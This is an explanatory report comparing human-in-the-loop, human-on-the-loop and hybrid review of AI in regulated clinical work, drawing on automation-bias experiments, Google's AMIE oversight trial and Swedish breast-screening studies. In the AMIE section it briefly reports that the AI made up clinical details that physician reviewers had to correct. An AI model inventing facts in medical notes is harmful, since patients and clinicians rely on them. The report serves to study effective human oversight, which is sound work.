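# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and hybrid review of AI in regulated clinical and quality decisions

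## The three review models and the words used for them

Human-in-the-loop (HITL), human-on-the-loop (HOTL) and hybrid review are three ways of dividing a decision between an AI system and people. Under HITL, no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. Under HOTL, outputs take effect by default while a person supervises and can stop, change or later correct them. Hybrid review uses HITL for some cases, or for some period, and HOTL for the rest. An organisation has to choose among them whenever an AI system helps decide whether a scan is normal, a prescription can be renewed or a manufacturing batch is acceptable. These terms have a long history outside medicine. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the difference between "in" and "on" the loop bears on whether a use of force is lawful.

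### One scan under each arrangement

Under human-in-the-loop (HITL) review, when an AI system marks a chest X-ray as normal, the mark is only a draft. A radiologist must open the image, agree or disagree, and sign the report before the referring doctor receives a result. If the radiologist is ill or busy, the report sits in a queue and the patient waits.

Under HOTL, the system sends the normal report itself. The radiologist may watch a running list of outgoing reports and hold one back, or read a selection at the end of the week and issue corrections. If nobody does either, the report stands, and the doctor and patient rely on it even if it is wrong.

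Under hybrid review, a rule determines which X-rays a radiologist must review before a report goes out. Suppose the system scores each image for how likely it is to show something abnormal. The department releases the reports on the lowest-scoring images automatically and sends the other images to a radiologist. If nobody acts, the reports on the lowest-scoring images still go out, while the other images wait.

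Now suppose the X-ray does show a small tumour, which the system missed. HITL gives a radiologist a chance to see it before anyone relies on the report. Under HOTL, someone might see it, but the model does not guarantee that anyone looks, and a weekly check comes after the patient has gone home reassured. Under hybrid review, the outcome depends on whether the tumour also got a low score, which is quite likely because the same system produced both the mark and the score.

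### A gate and a switch

Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, base their definitions on this question of what happens without the person. They object that the spatial words obscure more than they clarify. Computer scientists, for instance, use "human-in-the-loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples at a learning system's request and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation, although the two have very different effects on any given decision.

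Baum and Laux define HITL causally. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They compare this role to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, meaning when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person could prevent, modify or override an output or change the process itself. They compare this role to a switch because it can redirect a process that runs anyway.

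Baum and Laux test the distinction on an influential scale that ranks automation by level. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, a person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts automatically. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, from gate to switch. In the X-ray department, the two systems could look identical on an ordinary morning, with the same radiologist reading the same images at the same speed. But if an emergency calls the radiologist away for three hours, the approval system stops sending reports while the veto system continues.

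A supervisor may watch, see nothing wrong and do nothing. If the report needs the supervisor's endorsement, the arrangement is HITL, even if the endorsement has become routine. If the report would have gone out anyway, the supervisor made no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux do not regard such watching as idle, because the supervisor would have resisted a defective report. They also point out that a supervisor who does intervene becomes a necessary part of that outcome. An auditor therefore cannot tell from one corrected report alone which arrangement produced it, and would have to know what happens to reports when no one acts on them.

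HOTL itself comes in three timings:

- **Synchronous:** a person monitors the system in operation and can intervene before an output takes effect, as when the radiologist holds back an outgoing report.
- **Asynchronous:** a person reviews the work afterwards, in daily logs or weekly audits. The review changes how the system behaves in future, for instance through new settings or retraining. A hospital can still send out an amended report, but the first one has already had its effect.
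- **Anticipatory:** a person sets limits in advance. A department might let the system release reports only for adults, and only below a certain score. To count as involvement in the running process, and not simply as design, the limits must be open to revision in the light of how the system performs.

Elapsed time does not distinguish the first two. A review six hours after the AI's output still counts as synchronous if it happens before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency". Their example, a set of decisions released only after batch review, is awkward because a batch that cannot go out until a reviewer releases it seems to meet their own test for a gate. A batch that goes out at a set time unless someone stops it is clearly HOTL. Anyone who writes "batch review" into a procedure should therefore specify whether the batch waits for a reviewer's release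 or goes out unless someone stops it.

The label also depends on which steps are counted as part of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, but has influence over braking only if someone can adjust the settings beforehand. Similarly, a radiology system may reorder the reading list without anyone's approval, while every report still needs a signature. Calling the whole system "human-in-the-loop" would fit the reports but not the reordering, which can itself cause harm by delaying a reading.

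Neither definition covers how well the person does the job. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without looking, still counts as a human in the loop. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and able to step in to reduce risk substantially. They treat this as a demanding form of HOTL and conclude that a well-run HOTL arrangement may protect people better than a perfunctory HITL one. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, makes a similar distinction. EDPS (2025) defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the decisions, as opposed to a procedural formality, and "effective" oversight as having a tangible good effect on outcomes. The legal duties of oversight are separate from these descriptive terms.

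### What official documents call the same arrangements

Many readers will have first met the terms in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A High-Level Expert Group set up by the Commission drafted the guidelines, not the Commission itself. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, supports their key requirements but describes the guidelines as non-binding. It also says that supervision should fit the stakes, so an AI system that suggests an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that might misdiagnose a cancer.

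*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), brings the guidelines' definitions into medicine. CIOMS is a non-profit body that advises on medical products, and pharmacovigilance is the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines. CIOMS defines HITL as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, and HOTL as the capability for human intervention during the system's design and for monitoring of its operation. Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it.

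Human-in-command thus describes authority over the system, usually at the level of management, and it can exist alongside any of the review models. The difficulty lies in the other two definitions, because a *capability* to intervene is weaker than a *need* to. A radiologist with two hours to veto each report can intervene in every decision cycle. On the guidelines' wording that looks like HITL. On the causal definition it is HOTL, since the report goes out if the radiologist does nothing. Applying both sets of words to the X-ray department gives the following:

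| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Causal definition | Capability definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist must sign each report | The report waits | HITL | HITL |
| A radiologist has two hours to veto each report | The report goes out | HOTL, synchronous | HITL, on its wording |
| A radiologist audits reports weekly | The report has already gone out | HOTL, asynchronous | HOTL |
| A committee sets and revises the score limit for release | Reports below the limit go out | HOTL, anticipatory | HOTL |

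The CIOMS executive summary describes HITL as a decision that results from human-machine interaction, and HOTL as an arrangement in which the machine decides autonomously or otherwise returns a result that is "checked by a human". Eglovitch (2025) quoted this wording from the draft for regulatory professionals in *International group proposes best practices for AI in pharmacovigilance*, and the final version keeps it. However, "checked by a human" could describe either model. If a drug safety officer must check each result before the company uses it, the arrangement is HITL in causal terms, even if the machine did all the analysis and the officer changes nothing. If the company uses the result straight away and the officer checks some of the results later, it is HOTL. CIOMS acknowledges in the body of the report that the boundaries of these terms vary between sources and that organisations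 put them into practice differently.

Other sources are closer to the causal reading. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, describes HITL as a person validating or correcting the AI's suggestion before the action goes ahead. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller, Siewert and colleagues, 2025) summarises existing usage in much the same way, with people on the loop acting mainly as supervisors who intervene when necessary. It also records setups in which the AI operates with no direct human input or intervention.

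Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite the 2019 guidelines, but their risk framework defines HITL as a person's validation or approval before an action, and HOTL as autonomous operation under continuous supervision. They also tie each model to a level of risk, with HOTL for the lowest and human-in-command for the highest. This changes what human-in-command means. In one of their examples, a researcher reviews an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects each recommendation. Because each recommendation must pass this review before it takes effect, the example is HITL under the causal definition. Building risk into the definitions also makes them less useful for comparing the models, because it assumes that HOTL belongs only in low-risk work when that should be tested with evidence.

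For these reasons, this report uses the causal reading of these terms from here on. A mandatory check before an output takes effect is HITL, even if the procedure manual calls it something else.

### Forms of hybrid review

An organisation that does not require a person to approve every output must still decide which outputs a person will see. The most direct way is routing, in which a rule such as a risk score or a confidence threshold sends each case to full review, lighter review or automatic release. Escalation is when the system hands a case to a person because a rule or the system's own uncertainty requires it. Kandikatla and Radeljić give an example from clinical trials in which a system processes most non-serious adverse event reports by itself and flags those with coding discrepancies, or with doubts about seriousness or cause. They classify this as human-on-the-loop (HOTL) review,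 but the flagged reports cannot go forward until someone resolves them, so the arrangement combines required human approval for some reports with the ability to intervene in the rest.

Read strictly, Baum and Laux's definitions leave a routed process without a label. It is not HITL, because some outputs take effect with no human contribution, and it is not HOTL, because some cases produce no output until a person acts. Each branch has to be labelled separately, which is a good reason to keep "hybrid review" as its own term. The people who set the threshold between the branches exercise anticipatory control over every case that will pass below it, including cases that no one will ever open.

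Review can also vary over time. In staged release, an organisation starts by reviewing every case and reduces review when the system meets set performance conditions. CIOMS describes a version of this for drug safety work, in which reductions are based on indicators chosen beforehand. The same kind of X-ray could therefore fall under HITL in March and HOTL in September, with no change to the software. A useful description of such a system has to include the date or stage as well as the review model.

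Sample review checks a chosen share of outputs. If the department holds back one report in twenty until a radiologist has read it, only that report passes through a gate. If it releases all twenty and reads one afterwards, the review is asynchronous HOTL. The department can use a later sample to estimate how often the system errs, but this helps a patient whose report fell outside the sample only if the finding leads someone to go back and check that report.

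Finally, an organisation can divide the work by step within one workflow. CIOMS lists the stages of processing a drug safety report as collection, triage, data entry, quality review and medical assessment, followed by distribution to other databases. A company might let an AI system enter the data, with occasional checks, and require a physician to complete every medical assessment. The physician is then a gate for the assessment but not the data entry. If the system drops a symptom from the record, even a careful assessment may be based on an incomplete case. A reviewer at the last step can check the earlier ones only with access to the original material and time to consult it.

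Hybrid review is different from "hybrid intelligence", a term for how a person thinks with a machine. Baum and Laux use that term when a person's judgement depends on the machine's way of representing the problem, so that the person could not, even in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. An example is a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. They use "complementary intelligence" when the person could have formed the judgement independently, as when a radiologist sees an AI flag on a mammogram and then weighs the image and the patient's history.

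The distinction applies to both HITL and HOTL, so all four combinations are possible. Baum and Laux illustrate one of them with a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually come to follow the system's patterns. The clinician can still override the alerts, but effective supervision needs a judgement at least partly independent of the system, and long use has reduced that independence. A reviewer in this position may well miss the same cases the system misses.

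### What makes a decision "regulated"

A clinical or quality decision is regulated when law or binding professional rules govern how an organisation makes it, what evidence must support it and what records the organisation must keep for inspectors. For medicines, many of these are "good practice" (GxP) rules for making, testing and monitoring products, such as good manufacturing practice (GMP). CIOMS states that drug safety systems must comply with existing regulations and good pharmacovigilance practice whether or not they contain AI. Companies must also validate computerised systems, which means establishing and documenting that a system consistently meets its specified requirements from design until retirement. The EU's AI Act adds further requirements for AI-based medical software, which it places among its high-risk systems, including logging, documentation and human oversight. A hospital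 or manufacturer that changes its review model must therefore show why the new arrangement is acceptable, and continue to do so for as long as it uses that arrangement.

### Speed, error detection and accountability

The models can be compared across such different settings on three measures. The first is speed, which has two parts. The wait before the AI's output takes effect matters to the patient, and the staff time spent on each case matters to the organisation. One can be long while the other is short. For example, a radiologist may need only twenty seconds to sign a report that has waited two days. Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that human review can delay decisions in emergencies. CIOMS notes that a poor automated system may create more checking work than it removes.

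Measuring error detection also takes two numbers, the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. The catch rate is the share of all the AI's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. The total includes errors in outputs that nobody reviewed, so the catch rate may be low even if a reviewer catches every error in a small sample. The wrongful override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that a reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Both numbers are needed because a reviewer can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, approving everything leads to no wrongful overrides but catches no errors. A reviewer who reverses every "normal" result would catch every missed tumour but would also alarm every healthy patient whom the AI had correctly cleared.

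To measure either one, an evaluator needs an answer that does not come from the AI or the reviewer, such as a biopsy or the patient's later health. Agreement between reviewer and machine cannot replace that answer, because it is just as high when both are wrong. There are two well-known reasons to expect reviewers to miss errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The low prevalence effect is the tendency to miss rare targets more often than common ones, so a very accurate system can be harder to check than a mediocre one. CIOMS warns of both effects and of confirmation bias, and asks reviewers to consider that an unexpected output may be correct.

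Accountability concerns who answers for a wrong decision. The causal definitions offer a starting point, since a person who must sign contributes to every result, while a supervisor contributes directly only to the results he or she changes. But the person blamed is not always the one who had control. Kandikatla and Radeljić discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians, and even patients, take the blame for failures that began in the opaque behaviour of an AI system. A radiologist who signs four hundred AI-written reports in a shift is easy to identify when one is wrong. Whether it is fair to hold that radiologist responsible depends on whether the job allowed enough time to look at the images and whether the hospital gave the radiologist the information and authority to disagree.

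## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review guarantees that a person acts on every output, but it protects patients only if that person notices when an output is wrong. Researchers usually test this by deliberately giving clinicians incorrect AI advice and measuring how often they follow it. A hospital can rarely measure this in its daily work because it does not know at the time which outputs are wrong.

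### Wrong suggestions on medical images

In an early experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually controlled by the researchers. They made all the suggestions correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and made 12 of them wrong for the other 40.

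| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, still chose the wrong category for over half of the mammograms that carried a wrong suggestion. The least experienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how worrying an image was.

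These figures are a poor guide to screening in a clinic. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images alone, and the gap between the two columns combines the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no clinical consequences. In a large Swedish screening trial (see the next section), radiologists with real AI support found more cancers than radiologists without it.

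A smaller experiment found no harm among the most experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the blood vessels as aneurysms, which are bulges in a vessel wall. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings are too few to rule out a modest effect in that last group.

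In both experiments, the AI gave the reader something definite to disagree with. An AI system can also fail by marking nothing, which is more dangerous when the question is whether a scan is normal. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its designers deliberately included many errors, but it suggests that readers can treat the absence of a mark as advice that the scan is normal.

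### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which version each participant had received.

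Physicians who received the unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the sound recommendations were equally useful to both groups, the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, where it was about twice as large as the average gap. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the misled physicians would have done better with no recommendations.

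*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set-up with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Every physician faced clinically significant errors in three of six cases, and half of them also saw a warning display. The trial therefore measures the effect of the warning, not the harm from the errors, and its result appears with the other remedies below.

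Errors that researchers write may differ from those a model makes on its own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, left the model's own errors in place. They built CORA, a system that answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. For each question they then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

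Regrouping the published counts by who was right at the start shows where the gains and losses arose:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of these, a catch rate of about 34%. In the 644 decisions where CORA was right, they ended with a wrong answer 67 times, a wrongful override rate of about 10%. The physicians did much better with CORA than alone, but CORA's own answers would have scored 87.5%, about five points above the assisted physicians. On these questions, the physicians added more errors to CORA's answers than they removed. However, clinical cases are much less clear-cut than questions with one best answer,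 and a physician in a clinic may know things that the system does not.

Other trials found that a physician with a language model does not necessarily outperform the model alone. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI assistance improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but physicians with AI showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

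*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations (2.3%). Only 12 observations (0.2%) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 are a tenth of the AI's 120 errors, so the low overall rate of harm is due in large part to the AI's accuracy. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since a reader can reject the AI's mistake and still make a different one.

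### Why reviewers miss errors

Several mechanisms can produce the same missed error. They need separate explanations because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Reviewers can resist wrong AI advice despite automation bias. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of cases. When these physicians judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so part of this difference may come from questions on which the wrong answer was plausible anyway.

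In an experiment cited by Sánchez, the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A wrong answer after incorrect AI advice is not always automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same error without the advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents in breast imaging, therefore counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion.

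A reader who has seen hundreds of normal images comes to expect another one and may stop searching too soon. This low prevalence effect does not depend on trust in the AI. Experiments rarely recreate such low prevalence because they need enough errors or cancers to count. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied readers' behaviour on a set in which half of the mammograms showed cancer. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found only about five or six cancers per thousand women.

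An experiment that plants more errors than reviewers meet in practice overstates the total harm. But it may understate the chance that a reviewer misses any given error, because frequent errors keep people alert and may make them suspicious of the system. None of these experiments compared the same reviewers under common and rare errors, so they cannot show how much the catch rate falls as errors become rare.

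**Fatigue and time pressure** reduce the attention that a reviewer can give to each output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI system's actions stop paying close attention to them. Its examples come mostly from software work, but a physician with a long queue of drafts to sign has a similar job. Dratsch and colleagues saw average reading times fall during their experiment, which could reflect either declining care or growing familiarity with the task. Reviewers in the language-model trials were under less time pressure. Qazi and colleagues gave physicians an average of 12.5 minutes per case in 2025, while a radiologist who signs 400 reports in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each.

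**Loss of skill** takes longer to appear. A reviewer who relies on AI for months gets less practice at doing the task alone and may become less able to notice what the AI has missed. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez examines in detail. The study compared procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced AI detection into routine practice. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

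The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, Sánchez notes that the researchers did not randomise anyone and that the season, longer-term trends or the mix of patients could have changed between the two periods. For example, if doctors began to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the remaining procedures without any loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also urges caution. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which uses data from Norway's national endoscopy registry, describes evidence on long-term learning and deskilling as scarce. The Polish result is a good reason to monitor reviewers' unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI caused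 lasting harm.

### Why a better AI can be harder to check

As an AI improves, its reviewer finds fewer errors to correct. A careful reviewer finds several a day if the AI is wrong in one case in ten, but may work for days without finding any if it is wrong in one in a thousand. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails.

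A better model also no longer makes the obvious mistakes that any physician would notice, so its remaining errors are more likely to be ones the physician would make too. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 44 of CORA's 92 errors were on questions that the physician had also answered wrongly, and the physicians corrected none of those 44. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that error detection depends on how detectable the error is, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work.

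Deferring to the AI can even be sensible for an individual reviewer. In 219 decisions in the CORA study, only one of the physician's first answer and CORA's answer was right, and in 171 of them it was CORA's. A physician who always deferred would have corrected 171 wrong answers and abandoned 48 right ones. But if every physician always deferred, the organisation would be paying for a review that cannot stop any of the AI's errors. To be useful, the reviewer has to recognise the cases in which the AI is wrong.

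How easily a reviewer can catch an AI error depends on the task. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, but if checking an output takes nearly as long as doing the work from scratch, a reviewer under time pressure will probably not check it properly.

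### Which remedies have measured effects

Showing reviewers how far to trust each answer has the clearest support. In their 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues showed one group of physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. The researchers derived the rating and colour from the average of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

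The gain is meaningful but uncertain. The researchers tested both parts together, so they cannot tell whether the general figure or the traffic light produced it. The rating came from other models, not from ChatGPT's own confidence, so if those models share the original mistake, the physician could see a reassuring light on a wrong answer. Half of the cases contained planted errors, and the display may help less when warnings are rare or often false.

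Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Having reviewers decide first is meant to reduce this automation bias, but neither the CORA study nor the study by Everett and colleagues shows that it raises the share of AI errors they catch. Physicians in the CORA study committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, yet they abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first, so it cannot show whether deciding first kept physicians from abandoning more. Everett and colleagues tested AI both as a first and as a second opinion, and according to *AI Consilium* both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

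Deciding before seeing the AI's answer also has drawbacks. A physician who has committed to a wrong answer may defend it, and in the CORA study 61 of the 171 wrong first answers remained wrong even though CORA had the right one. The reviewer must also do the whole task each time, which loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. However, the organisation gets a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. It can use this to check whether the reviewer changed their answer afterwards and, once the true outcome is known, whether the change was right.

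Despite their popularity, explanations have not reliably helped reviewers catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that a separate method computes after the AI has made its prediction, so they can be persuasive without reflecting how the system reached it. In the CORA study, apparent support from citations was associated with better use of correct advice but weaker resistance to wrong advice.

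The evidence on whether training helps reviewers catch AI errors is incomplete. The physicians in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had all taken the 20-hour course, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course made the loss smaller. In the RSNA press release, Dratsch suggests teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, but his experiment did not test either idea.

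So far, planting known errors is better established as a way to measure reviewers' performance than as a way to improve it. A hospital could use the researchers' method by adding a few cases with known wrong outputs to the normal queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would directly estimate the catch rate under real workloads. It might also counter the low prevalence effect by making errors less rare, but none of the experiments described here tested whether reviewers catch more genuine errors as a result. The hospital would also need a reliable way to keep planted errors out of patients' records.

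### Physician review of Google's AMIE

Most of the experiments so far concern a single answer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a whole workflow, in which an AI system interviews the patient and a physician later makes the decision. The system, a guarded version of Google's conversational diagnostic system AMIE, asks about symptoms and medical history by text but must not give the patient a diagnosis or any individual advice. A separate component checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it.

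After the interview, the system writes a structured medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both in an interface that also shows the full conversation, edits them if needed, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Vedadi and colleagues call this "asynchronous oversight" because the review can happen long after the interview. In the causal terms used here, it is HITL because the patient receives no diagnosis or plan until the physician authorises it.

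The researchers tested the workflow on 60 invented cases. Trained actors played each patient three times, once with guarded AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians worked under the same ban on advice and wrote the same kinds of notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them. A separate panel of physicians rated the notes before and after the reviewers' edits.

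Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. This estimate comes from a comparison with an earlier study, so it is less reliable than a difference measured within one trial. Reviewers spent slightly longer on AMIE's drafts than on human clinicians' drafts, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. The 40% figure also excludes the time patients waited for a physician to open the case.

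AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases by an automated rating, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The raters judged the overall result after review to be better with AMIE. The reviewing physicians accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases.

The physicians' edits, however, improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of 60 cases (6.7%) and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). The same kind of review improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 20% of cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 16.7%. A stronger draft has less to improve and more that edits can make worse, and Vedadi and colleagues note that part of this pattern may be regression to the mean.

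The reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and they improved its follow-up recommendations. But they tended to make its choice of tests worse, and the panel considered the final message inappropriately edited in 43.3% of cases. These results suggest that a physician's time might be better spent checking facts and follow-up than rewriting the diagnosis.

Several features of the trial could have made the reviewers look worse than they would in practice. They had no special training for the task, could not easily contact the patient, and did not know which tests the imagined clinic could offer. Some edits served purposes such as billing, which the panel may not have valued. Vedadi and colleagues also accept that the human clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way, so their scores do not fairly measure normal practice. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's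 parent company, which funded the study.

The simulated patients limit the results in other ways. Each actor followed a script with a known answer and communicated only by text, whereas real patients may leave out important facts, have several conditions at once, or look much sicker than they sound. Actors also do not get sicker after a missed diagnosis, so the trial could measure how raters judged a plan but not whether the physician's review prevented harm.

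## Breast screening: the AI decides how many people read an image

The experiments described so far relied on invented cases, exam questions or planted errors. Breast screening offers evidence from routine care, because radiologists have read hundreds of thousands of mammograms with AI support. Researchers have counted the cancers the radiologists found and, in Sweden, those that were diagnosed later.

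### Double reading and consensus

Cancer is rare among screened women and a single reader can easily miss it, so European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per thousand women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 extra readings.

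In Germany, the two radiologists read independently. If either finds the image suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, and two radiologists settle difficult cases together. Both are human-in-the-loop (HITL) systems in which more than one person reviews each image.

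Double reading is hard to sustain where breast radiologists are scarce, and it still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. AI could help with either problem. A programme can use it to replace one reader, to decide how many people read each image, or to mark suspicious areas for readers who make the final decision.

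### Sweden's MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI to set the number of readers and to mark suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI.

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read images that scored 10 or that the software failed to score. The developers had calibrated the system to put about a tenth of images at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten had a single reader.

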